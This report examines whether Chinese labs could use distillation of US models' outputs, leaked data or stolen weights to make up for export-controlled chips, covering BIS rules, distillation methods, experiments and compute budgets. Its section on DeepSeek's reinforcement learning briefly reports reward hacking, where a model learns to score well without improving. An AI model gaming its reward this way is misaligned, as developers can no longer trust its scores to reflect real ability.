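# Whether copied or leaked data could let Chinese AI labs match frontier models without advanced chips

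## What chips, data and model outputs each contribute to a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Building one takes thousands of specialised processors, and American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to limit how many of these Chinese companies can get. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the aim as keeping those companies short of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier models.

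Data, the finished model file and engineers' knowledge matter as well as chips, and they can be sent over a network or carried in someone's memory. How far they can make up for missing chips depends on which stage of the work they replace.

### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, together with a program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds in text, code and other data, usually many trillions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and after each batch a program adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token a little better. The cost in arithmetic follows a rule of thumb: about six operations for each weight and each token. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and then only those active weights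 count. A model with 100 billion active weights that sees 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

of training compute, where FLOP stands for single arithmetic operations. (These are round figures for illustration and describe no particular model.) Nvidia's H100, a chip of 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of that. The run above would keep 10,000 such chips busy for about five weeks. They also need fast links between them, because they exchange results at every step.

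Most pretraining text comes from the open web, so any large company can collect it. Developers need skill to filter that text, choose the model's design and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. They also run many smaller experiments before the final training run, and plenty of those yield nothing useful, so the size of the final run understates how much chip time the model required.

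A newly pretrained model can continue text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or work through long problems. Post-training is meant to fix that. Developers train the model on examples of good replies written by people or other models. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Data for post-training are scarce and expensive. They include hard questions with checkable answers, programming tasks with automatic tests, and reasoning traces, which are the working a model writes out before its final answer. Reinforcement learning can also use a lot of computing power, because the model has to generate every attempt.

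A model also needs chips after training, to answer its users. Generating text takes about two operations per active weight per token. If the example model handled a trillion tokens a day, it would perform 2 × 10²³ operations daily, and after sixty days serving would have used more computation than pretraining. Serving needs little new data, but it needs chips for as long as the service lasts. A company that is short of them has to ration use, charge more or offer a smaller model.

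### What can cross a border without a chip

Training data, model outputs, weights and know-how can all pass from an American developer to a Chinese one without any transfer of hardware. They replace quite different parts of the work of building a model, though people often call them all "stolen AI" in public debate.

Leaked training data saves a developer the labour of collecting, filtering and writing it. That saving is small for ordinary web text, which a Chinese developer can gather for itself, and much larger for post-training material that took specialists months to prepare. Leaked data saves few chips, because the developer still has to run the training.

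Model outputs are the answers, code and sometimes reasoning traces that a customer gets from a running model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Somebody else has already spent the computing power that produced this training data. A former Alibaba engineer described this as the attraction for Chinese teams in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times article based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The engineer said a team pays once for the answer to a difficult question and can then train on it repeatedly. Distillation can use very few outputs. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples. But they used these to improve Qwen2.5-72B,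 a model that Alibaba had already pretrained at its own expense. Reuters concludes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

A model's weights are the result of its training, so a thief who gets them skips both pretraining and post-training. At one byte per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights takes up 3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running the model still takes many chips. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single working copy needs at least 22 H200s just to hold the weights, and a public service needs many copies. The thief can train the stolen model further, which also takes chips, but doesn't get the original developer's later improvements.

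Know-how is harder to define. It includes knowing which mixture of data worked, which design failed at large scale, and how to recover a training run that has started to go wrong. It spreads through published papers and staff who change employers. It helps a lab with few chips avoid failed experiments and get more out of the chips it has, but the lab can't complete any stage of building a model with know-how alone.

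All four are awkward to control because, unlike hardware, they are files that can be copied for almost nothing. The owner still has the original and may not notice. A chip can do only one job at a time, and a second chip has to be made in a factory.

Data is not a simple replacement for chips, and a lab may run short of both at once. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Z.AI, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. One of them said that American companies' safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that new US limits on computing power could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. This is one anonymous account, and Z.AI did not immediately respond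 to it. If it is right, Z.AI was relying on both the outputs of American models and American chips to build GLM-5.5.

### What the US chip controls cover in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, rates chips by "total processing performance", or TPP. TPP is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800.

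The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, governs direct sales. It allows case-by-case review of exports to users in China and Macau for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H200 or AMD's MI325X. The exporter must certify, among other things, that no American customer will wait longer as a result and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's shipments to US users. An independent American laboratory must test the chips first. Faster chips still face a presumption of denial, and The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* lists Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Rubin, as barred.

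US approval to sell H200 chips to China has not led to a steady supply. Nvidia sold US$2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to Chinese customers in a single quarter. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing also restricts the imports because it wants its companies to use Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

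Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security had once advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will directly or indirectly provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers later changes of use, so it can apply to chips already installed abroad.

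The bureau reviews licence applications case by case, so this is not a flat ban. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence "or face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts American companies that file reports. According to another law firm's note, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for Chinese companies.

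National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 TPP at one data centre or across linked ones. At the H100's rating, that is about 760 chips, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from the news site TechCrunch. On 750 H100s, the pretraining run calculated earlier would take about fifteen months, too long to be useful. A leaner model with 30 billion active weights and 15 trillion training tokens would take three and a half months at the same efficiency. The threshold therefore stops very large rented runs but leaves room for modest ones. It probably restricts serving less, because an operator can spread users over separate sites, and the rule adds up capacity only where sites are linked.

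The November rule tightened US export controls on machines, but it also removed a control that bears directly on data, the only US export classification for finished models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had created that control in January 2025, and it covered the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. The government never enforced the framework, and the November rule removed the rest of it as well.

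### What "match" and "without advanced compute" can mean

People who disagree about whether Chinese labs can match frontier models without advanced chips are often answering different questions.

"Match" may mean that a Chinese model reaches today's best score some months from now. This is the easiest version, because the score stays fixed while techniques and prices improve. It may mean equalling the best model on the day that model comes out, which is far harder for a developer that learns from the model's outputs, because there are none to collect before it is running. Or it may mean doing as well on tasks unlike those in the usual tests, and doing so for millions of users. Good scores on familiar tests are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar tasks, and serving millions of users takes chips no matter how the developer got the model.

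"Without advanced compute" can be read in three ways. The strictest is that Chinese labs use no leading American chips at all, whether bought, rented or smuggled. A weaker reading is that they have some, but fewer than their rivals. A third counts only chips that a company has lawfully imported and ignores rented and smuggled ones. The choice matters because rented and smuggled chips may be a large source of computing power. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. It also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China. If he is right, some of the best-known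 Chinese models do not meet the strict definition.

Moonshot AI shows how much hangs on the reading. It usually leaves six months between major releases and expects twelve or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely, according to the people whom The Business Times cites. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that each release equals the best American model of four months before. With a release every six months, Moonshot trails by four months on release day and by ten on the eve of the next release, seven on average. With a release every twelve months the range is four to sixteen and the average ten. (This is generous to Moonshot, since a loss of chips would probably make each release weaker as well as later.)

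Moonshot eventually reaches today's best score in both cases, though it takes longer in the second. It does not equal the best model at release in either case. Neither figure establishes how many users it could serve. If "without advanced compute" is read strictly, Moonshot's record so far provides no evidence, because the company has been using computing power abroad.

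## How one model is trained on another's outputs, and how much carries over

Distillation started as a way for companies to shrink their own models. A large network is accurate but slow and expensive to run, so its developer uses it as a "teacher" and trains a smaller "student" to imitate it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and standard formula. They worked at Google and could read every number inside the teacher. A company that copies a rival's product sees only the text the product returns, so it needs a different method, and its student learns less from each reply.

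### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A network that chooses among options, such as digits or tokens, first computes a score z for each option. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that unlikely options get a visible share. Hinton and colleagues gave both networks the same input, set both to the same high temperature, and trained the student to minimise

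loss = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets are equal. (The factor T² makes up for a training signal that would otherwise shrink as the temperature rises.) Where they knew the correct answer, they added a second term, with a lower weight, that rewarded the student for giving it.

The method works because the probabilities a model assigns to wrong answers carry information. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good classifier is very unlikely to mistake it for a garbage truck, and far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. A student model that matches both probabilities learns something about what cars look like that it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

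In a test by Hinton and colleagues on handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network, the student, made 146 when it trained on the labels alone and 74 when it also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training set. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, mostly because one internal setting made it answer "3" too rarely. After they corrected that setting, it recognised 98.6% of the threes. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits.

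This method does not work with a service that returns only text. At each step, the provider's computers draw one token from the teacher's probabilities and send the customer only that token. Customers cannot see the probabilities, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues point out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), so the copier has no p to put into the formula. In principle, the copier could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, because the share of replies that contain a given token approaches the teacher's probability for it. But some of the useful probabilities in the digit example are around one in a million, so the copier would need about a million replies to see such an option once.

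A copier usually collects only one reply, or a handful, per question, which narrows what the student model learns. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), ten small student models learned biomedical question answering from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and all of them spread their probabilities over a narrower range of replies than GPT-2 did.

### What a copier can do with text alone

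The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which repeats the next-token exercise of pretraining on a much smaller and better text. The copier collects questions, sends them to the teacher, stores the replies and trains the student to minimise

loss = −Σ log P(rₖ | q, r₁ … rₖ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the student gives to token k of the reply r, given the question q and the tokens before it in the reply. The sum runs over every token of every reply. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) focuses on this form of distillation because developers use it widely.

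The copier can filter the teacher's replies before training on them. A program can compare a maths answer with the known solution, run code against tests and throw out garbled text. The remaining replies are then better than the teacher's average. One example of a teacher is DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the model solves 79.8% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard secondary-school competition, on a single attempt. With 64 attempts, it solves 90.0% at least once. A developer who samples 64 replies per problem and keeps the correct ones therefore gets worked solutions to more problems than the model typically solves in one attempt.

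Reasoning traces give a student model much more to imitate than answers do. The answer to a maths problem may be one number, while the trace can run to thousands of tokens and include the choice of method, the intermediate results and often a corrected mistake. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training on each, with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, as the student and the commercial models GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview as teachers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored 0.8% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on traces. On the harder MATH set, the corresponding scores were 1.0%, 11.3%, and between 12% and 16%.

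Part of the large gain on GSM8K may come from learning the answer format, because the untrained student scored below 1% on school arithmetic, which suggests that it mostly failed to set out an answer in the expected form. On MATH, training on traces raised the score by at most about five points over training on answers alone. Providers often hide the full trace and show customers a summary. In the same experiment, the student learned less from summaries than from full traces, though still a useful amount, and generally less still from answers alone.

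A copier can also let the student write its own attempts and have the teacher grade them. Grades feed into reinforcement learning. In DeepSeek's version the model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer becomes more or less likely according to its advantage:

A = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

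DeepSeek scored maths and code answers using fixed rules and tests. For general questions, it had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair with the order shuffled, and kept the pairs with a clear winner. It then trained a scoring model on 66,000 such pairs. DeepSeek used its own models throughout this step, but a rival's model could make the same comparisons through a text interface. This approach is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to produce answers that score well without being better. DeepSeek saw enough reward hacking that it used the preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning.

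A teacher model can also write the tests used to check a student model's solutions. DeepSeek had collected 7,655 problems from programming competitions whose official tests are not public. It had another of its models, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated test inputs. It then discarded tests that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known wrong ones. Tests like these may be more useful to a copier than answers, because the student can practise against them as often as its developer's chips allow. The student can also pass them with solutions that the teacher would never have found.

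Developers often mix these methods. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes a recipe for coding agents in which the student, a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, writes its own problem-solving actions. GPT-5.1 supplies only the examples of how to manage memory during a long task. The developers then use reinforcement learning on 2,194 problems, which they picked because attempts at them sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. By the formula above, those are the problems a model can learn from. In such a recipe, the teacher's text is a small part of the training data, and it would be hard to determine how much of the final ability came from it.

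### Experiments from 2023 to 2025

Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the cheapest form of copying on early open models. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations gathered from public websites and chat servers. Paid raters then compared the imitators' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

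On benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the imitators did no better than the original base models, and on some tests they did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model. Imitation training also raised the share of replies with an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data.

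Their point about base models has held up well, but the rest of their conclusion has held up less well. They worked with weak student models and with chat transcripts that nobody had filtered for correctness. They had no long reasoning traces, since no public model then produced them. They also said they had not tried using the teacher's feedback for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek repeated the experiment under much better conditions. It used R1 to generate about 800,000 samples, then fine-tuned six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on those samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. To test whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher, it also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems.

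Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, asked how few training examples would be enough. They started with 59,029 questions and collected a reasoning trace for each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which then returned its traces to customers. They dropped badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favoring those with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

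The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. MATH-500 contains competition maths problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before any of this training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
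| s1: 1,000 Gemini traces | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with forced longer thinking | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after 800,000 R1 samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 itself | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

On AIME, training on R1's outputs brought the 32-billion-weight student most of the way to its teacher's score. A second student, trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning instead, scored more than 25 points below the first. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is the better way to improve a small model. That conclusion is fair but limited, because the distilled student benefited from reinforcement learning already done on R1, a model with 671 billion weights, while the other student had only its own reinforcement learning on a much smaller network. DeepSeek also owned the teacher and could sample from it without limit. On GPQA Diamond, the distilled student trailed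 R1 by a wider margin, more than nine points, perhaps because those questions depend more on knowledge of science than on habits of reasoning.

The s1 student model improved even though a grading model judged only 53.6% of its 1,000 training traces to be correct. It seems to have learned to work at length, try approaches and check them, but little new mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the natural explanation that the ability was already in the pretrained weights and the examples drew it out. Choosing the 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, made the AIME results about 30% worse on average, while training on the full pool of 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000.

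s1 is known partly for the result in the fourth row of the table. When the model was about to stop thinking, the software suppressed the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often led the model to find a mistake. This raised its AIME score from 15 out of 30 problems to 17, compared with 18 for its Gemini teacher, though a difference of one or two problems could easily be luck. Muennighoff and colleagues presented the rise in scores with thinking time as a simple reproduction of how OpenAI's o1 improves when it thinks longer. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that most of the rise comes from the lower end of the curve, where the software lowers the model's score by cutting it off early. Models that learned to think longer through reinforcement learning exceed their earlier best scores when given more time, and Wu argues that s1's imitation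 reproduces the appearance of this behaviour more than its benefit.

### Copying agents

An agent works through many steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the training unit as a trajectory, which consists of an instruction, a task description, and a sequence of actions, each paired with what the environment returned. For a coding agent, an action might open a file or run the tests. A lab copying an agent therefore needs working software environments as well as access to the teacher model.

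With those in place, the method transfers a lot. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) contains more than 200,000 coding trajectories in nine programming languages from two Chinese models, Minimax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. The best scores from student models trained on it were 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software faults, and 36.8% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Because both teachers are Chinese, a Chinese lab that wants agent demonstrations can get useful ones without using an American service.

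A lab can also use a weaker teacher if it builds the demonstrations well. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compares recipes for turning solved faults into training trajectories. The best recipe gives the teacher privileged information while it prepares the demonstration. Replacing one teacher, a Qwen coding model with 480 billion weights, with the weaker GLM-5 changed the students' gains by no more than 0.2 percentage points. This result covers one recipe and students of 14 and 32 billion weights, so it does not show that teacher quality never matters, but it suggests that a teacher's benchmark score is a poor measure of how useful its outputs are as training data. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) treats the two as separate quantities for the same reason. It compares Claude Opus 4.6 with three Chinese teachers using only tasks that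 all four solved, so that any difference between the students comes from how each teacher solved them.

### A formula for the size of the transfer

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the transfer systematically. Working at Apple, they trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text. They found that a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. Their formula for the student's loss is

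Lₛ = Lₜ + Lₜ^(−c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ / (d·U))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Lₛ and Lₜ are the losses of the student and the teacher. N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. U is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

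The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last bracket, call it K, makes the penalty smaller for a bigger student or one with more data. The factor Lₜ^(−c₀) makes it larger as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. The two effects of a better teacher pull in opposite directions. When the teacher is much stronger than the student, the square bracket is close to 1 and the formula shrinks to

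Lₛ ≈ Lₜ + K / Lₜ^c₀

which has its minimum where Lₜ^(c₀+1) = c₀K. Below that point, improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. As the student grows, K falls, and the best teacher for it becomes a stronger one. A lab with a large, well-trained student can therefore make use of a frontier teacher that would be wasted on a small one.

The main practical result is that the benefit of distillation depends on whether a teacher already exists. If one does, distillation gives a better student than ordinary pretraining up to a certain computing budget, which rises with the student's size. Beyond that budget, ordinary pretraining does as well. If a developer must also train the teacher, and wants only one student, distillation never gives a better result. A copier is in the first position, because its teacher already exists. But the experiments gave the student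 the teacher's full probabilities for every token of English web text, which is far better access than a paying customer has. They also measured text prediction, not reasoning or coding, so the constants are of little use for predicting how well a copier would do on those tasks.

### What limits the transfer

Of the limits on how much carries over, the student's own pretraining has the clearest evidence. DeepSeek trained six students on R1's samples, and the four Qwen models among them scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% on AIME as their size rose from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. But the 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 70.0%, less than a Qwen model half as large, presumably because Qwen's pretraining had prepared it better for maths. These students are small by current standards (the planned GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion weights), so the results don't show how close a very large student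 would come to a frontier teacher, though the trend suggests it would come closer than these did.

Coverage also limits what carries over, because a student improves on the kinds of question that the copier asked. Gudibande and colleagues measured this with Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Their 13-billion-weight model scored 20 before imitation training, and ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation training on the public conversations lowered the student's score to 15, while training on 6,000 short factual questions, which ChatGPT had generated from ten examples, raised it to 27. A copier can therefore transfer a particular skill with a modest number of well-chosen questions, but copying a whole product requires questions about everything the product does.

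Hinton's student model learned to recognise a digit that its training set left out. It could do this because the teacher model's labels for images of other digits included the probability that each was the missing one. Text carries far less of this indirect information, so a copier who works from text has to question the model about each ability the copy lacks. The copier also has to know which abilities are missing, which is difficult when users discover some of them only months after a model's release.

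In fine-tuning, the student always continues from a point that the teacher reached. When it works alone, it makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made and ends up in situations that no demonstration covered. This problem grows with the length of the task. For example, a student that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time, compared with 90% if it got each step right 99.9% of the time.

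A trace can be correct but of little use to a given student model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing this by showing the student part of a correct solution, letting it continue many times, and counting how often it reaches the right answer. If it rarely does, the trace passes through steps that the student cannot build on. Small models especially tend to struggle with traces from much stronger reasoners.

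On-policy distillation corrects the student's own errors more directly. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher supplies its probability for every token in it, so training can correct the specific tokens where the student went wrong. A developer can get these probabilities by running an open-weight teacher on its own machines. A text-only service doesn't return them, so a customer has to submit the attempts for written comments or grades, which give a much coarser signal and take more exchanges.

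A teacher's ability limits what a student can gain by imitation alone, and its faults carry over too. *Open-SWE-Traces* warns that its students probably inherit the biases and systematic errors of the two models that produced the data. But in pretraining experiments, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that making a teacher larger or training it for longer could make the student worse, which is consistent with the capacity gap. It also found that teachers weaker than the student could still improve it.

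### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues wrote that imitation models are "roughly upper-bounded" by the model they imitate. A reader could easily infer from this that a company that copies can never lead.

In experiments where the student only imitates the teacher's text, it mostly does not surpass the teacher. All six of DeepSeek's students scored below R1 on every benchmark the company reported, and s1 finished just behind Gemini on AIME. But a student can surpass its teacher, because filtering gives it better answers than the teacher produces on average. Busbridge and colleagues also saw some students reach a lower loss than their teachers, although their formula does not allow for this because it adds a penalty that is always positive. A strong student can gain from a weak teacher because the student has knowledge of its own.

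The bound no longer holds once reinforcement learning follows, because a program that checks a proof or runs a test can reward a correct answer that the teacher could not have produced. *Dr. OPD* (2026) demonstrates this directly on a small scale. Students with 1.7 billion weights stayed well behind their 4-billion-weight Qwen teacher under ordinary on-policy distillation. The modified method also rewards the student for correct final answers and uses that reward to decide which of the teacher's corrections to follow, and a smaller student trained this way could overtake its teacher. When teacher and student were the same size, a student that had already been through instruction training beat its teacher on all five benchmarks.

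R1's own development supports the same conclusion at a much larger scale. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from its base model by reinforcement learning alone. It then used R1-Zero to write several thousand reasoning traces, cleaned them up using DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators, and fine-tuned the base model to imitate them. More reinforcement learning and fine-tuning produced R1. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, R1-Zero solved 17%. The new model solved 23% after the first fine-tuning, 30% after the next round of reinforcement learning and 34% at the end. On GPQA Diamond, however, R1 scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%.

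Imitation may make the later reinforcement learning much more effective. For example, if a hypothetical model solves a type of problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts at each problem, only 15% of these groups of attempts will contain a right answer, and the model learns nothing from the other 85%. If imitation raises its success rate to 20%, 97% of groups will contain a right answer. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve its six student models substantially but left the experiment to others.

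Reinforcement learning can add ability without a teacher, even when a model has had no o1-style reasoning to copy, although the level reached in DeepSeek's test was low. Recent base models may have already learned from a great deal of such reasoning on the web, so DeepSeek used Qwen2-Math-7B, a model from August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version.

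A copier can therefore take the lead in principle, but it may not do so in practice. Surpassing a 4-billion-weight teacher on five tests is much easier than surpassing the best model in the world, and the students in *Dr. OPD* had access to their teacher's probabilities. A lab that wants to surpass a frontier teacher needs a strong base model, problems hard enough that the teacher often fails them, a reliable way to check the answers, and the chips to generate very large numbers of attempts. DeepSeek's early reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion weights produced no meaningful gain on AIME, and it saw substantial gains only from 32 billion weights upwards. DeepSeek concludes that further advances may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

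The company that built the teacher can run the same kind of training, and it starts earlier. To overtake it, the copying lab has to improve its model faster from that point on. Its best chance is in maths and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. DeepSeek found automatic scoring much less dependable for open-ended writing and other work that only a judge can assess. Training a student on that work still depends on judgements from people or another model, and if that model is the teacher, the student is still trained partly to match the teacher's preferences.

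## How much computing power copying still needs

A lab that trains on a rival's answers still has to build a model that can learn from them, improve it with reinforcement learning, spend computing power on failed experiments and run the finished model for its users. Copied data greatly reduces the computing power needed for some of this work and does almost nothing for the rest. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token and generating text takes about two, which allows a rough estimate of the total.

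### A budget for one model

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, makes a convenient student because Moonshot published the figures that the calculation needs. The company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), gives 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. For the copied data, take 151 million exchanges, where an exchange is one request to a model and its reply. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes that many to Alibaba between May and July 2026. (Anthropic is the American developer of the Claude models, and the count is its own. Alibaba trains Qwen models, not Kimi, so the pairing is only for illustration.) At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange,

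copied data = 1.51 × 10⁸ × 2,000 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹¹ tokens

fine-tuning = 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3.0 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.8 × 10²² FLOP

pretraining = 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Training on the copied data therefore takes about 2% as much computing power as pretraining. The number of weights cancels out, so the share would be the same for a larger model pretrained on the same number of tokens.

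The table also covers reinforcement learning and serving. For reinforcement learning, it assumes the model works through 100,000 problems in ten rounds, attempting each problem 16 times per round and writing 20,000 tokens per attempt. An H100-day is the computing one H100 chip does in a day, at 40% of its peak speed in training and an assumed 10% when generating text. Generation is slower because the model produces tokens one at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

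| Part of the budget | Assumed size | FLOP | H100-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.5 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 86,000 |
| Fine-tuning on copied data | 0.3 trillion tokens | 5.8 × 10²² | 1,700 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 trillion tokens, generated and then trained on | 8.2 × 10²² | 4,100 |
| Serving users for one day | 1 trillion generated tokens | 6.4 × 10²² | 7,400 |

On 750 H100s, roughly the threshold in the November rule on remote access, the fine-tuning would take a little over two days and the pretraining almost four months. Serving a trillion tokens a day would require 7,400 chips for as long as the service ran, enough to repeat the pretraining in twelve days.

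The amount of copied data in the example is realistic for a model of this size. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 33 billion active weights whose developers used about 8.2 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 0.3 trillion in post-training. The copied exchanges could therefore supply all the post-training data for a comparable model.

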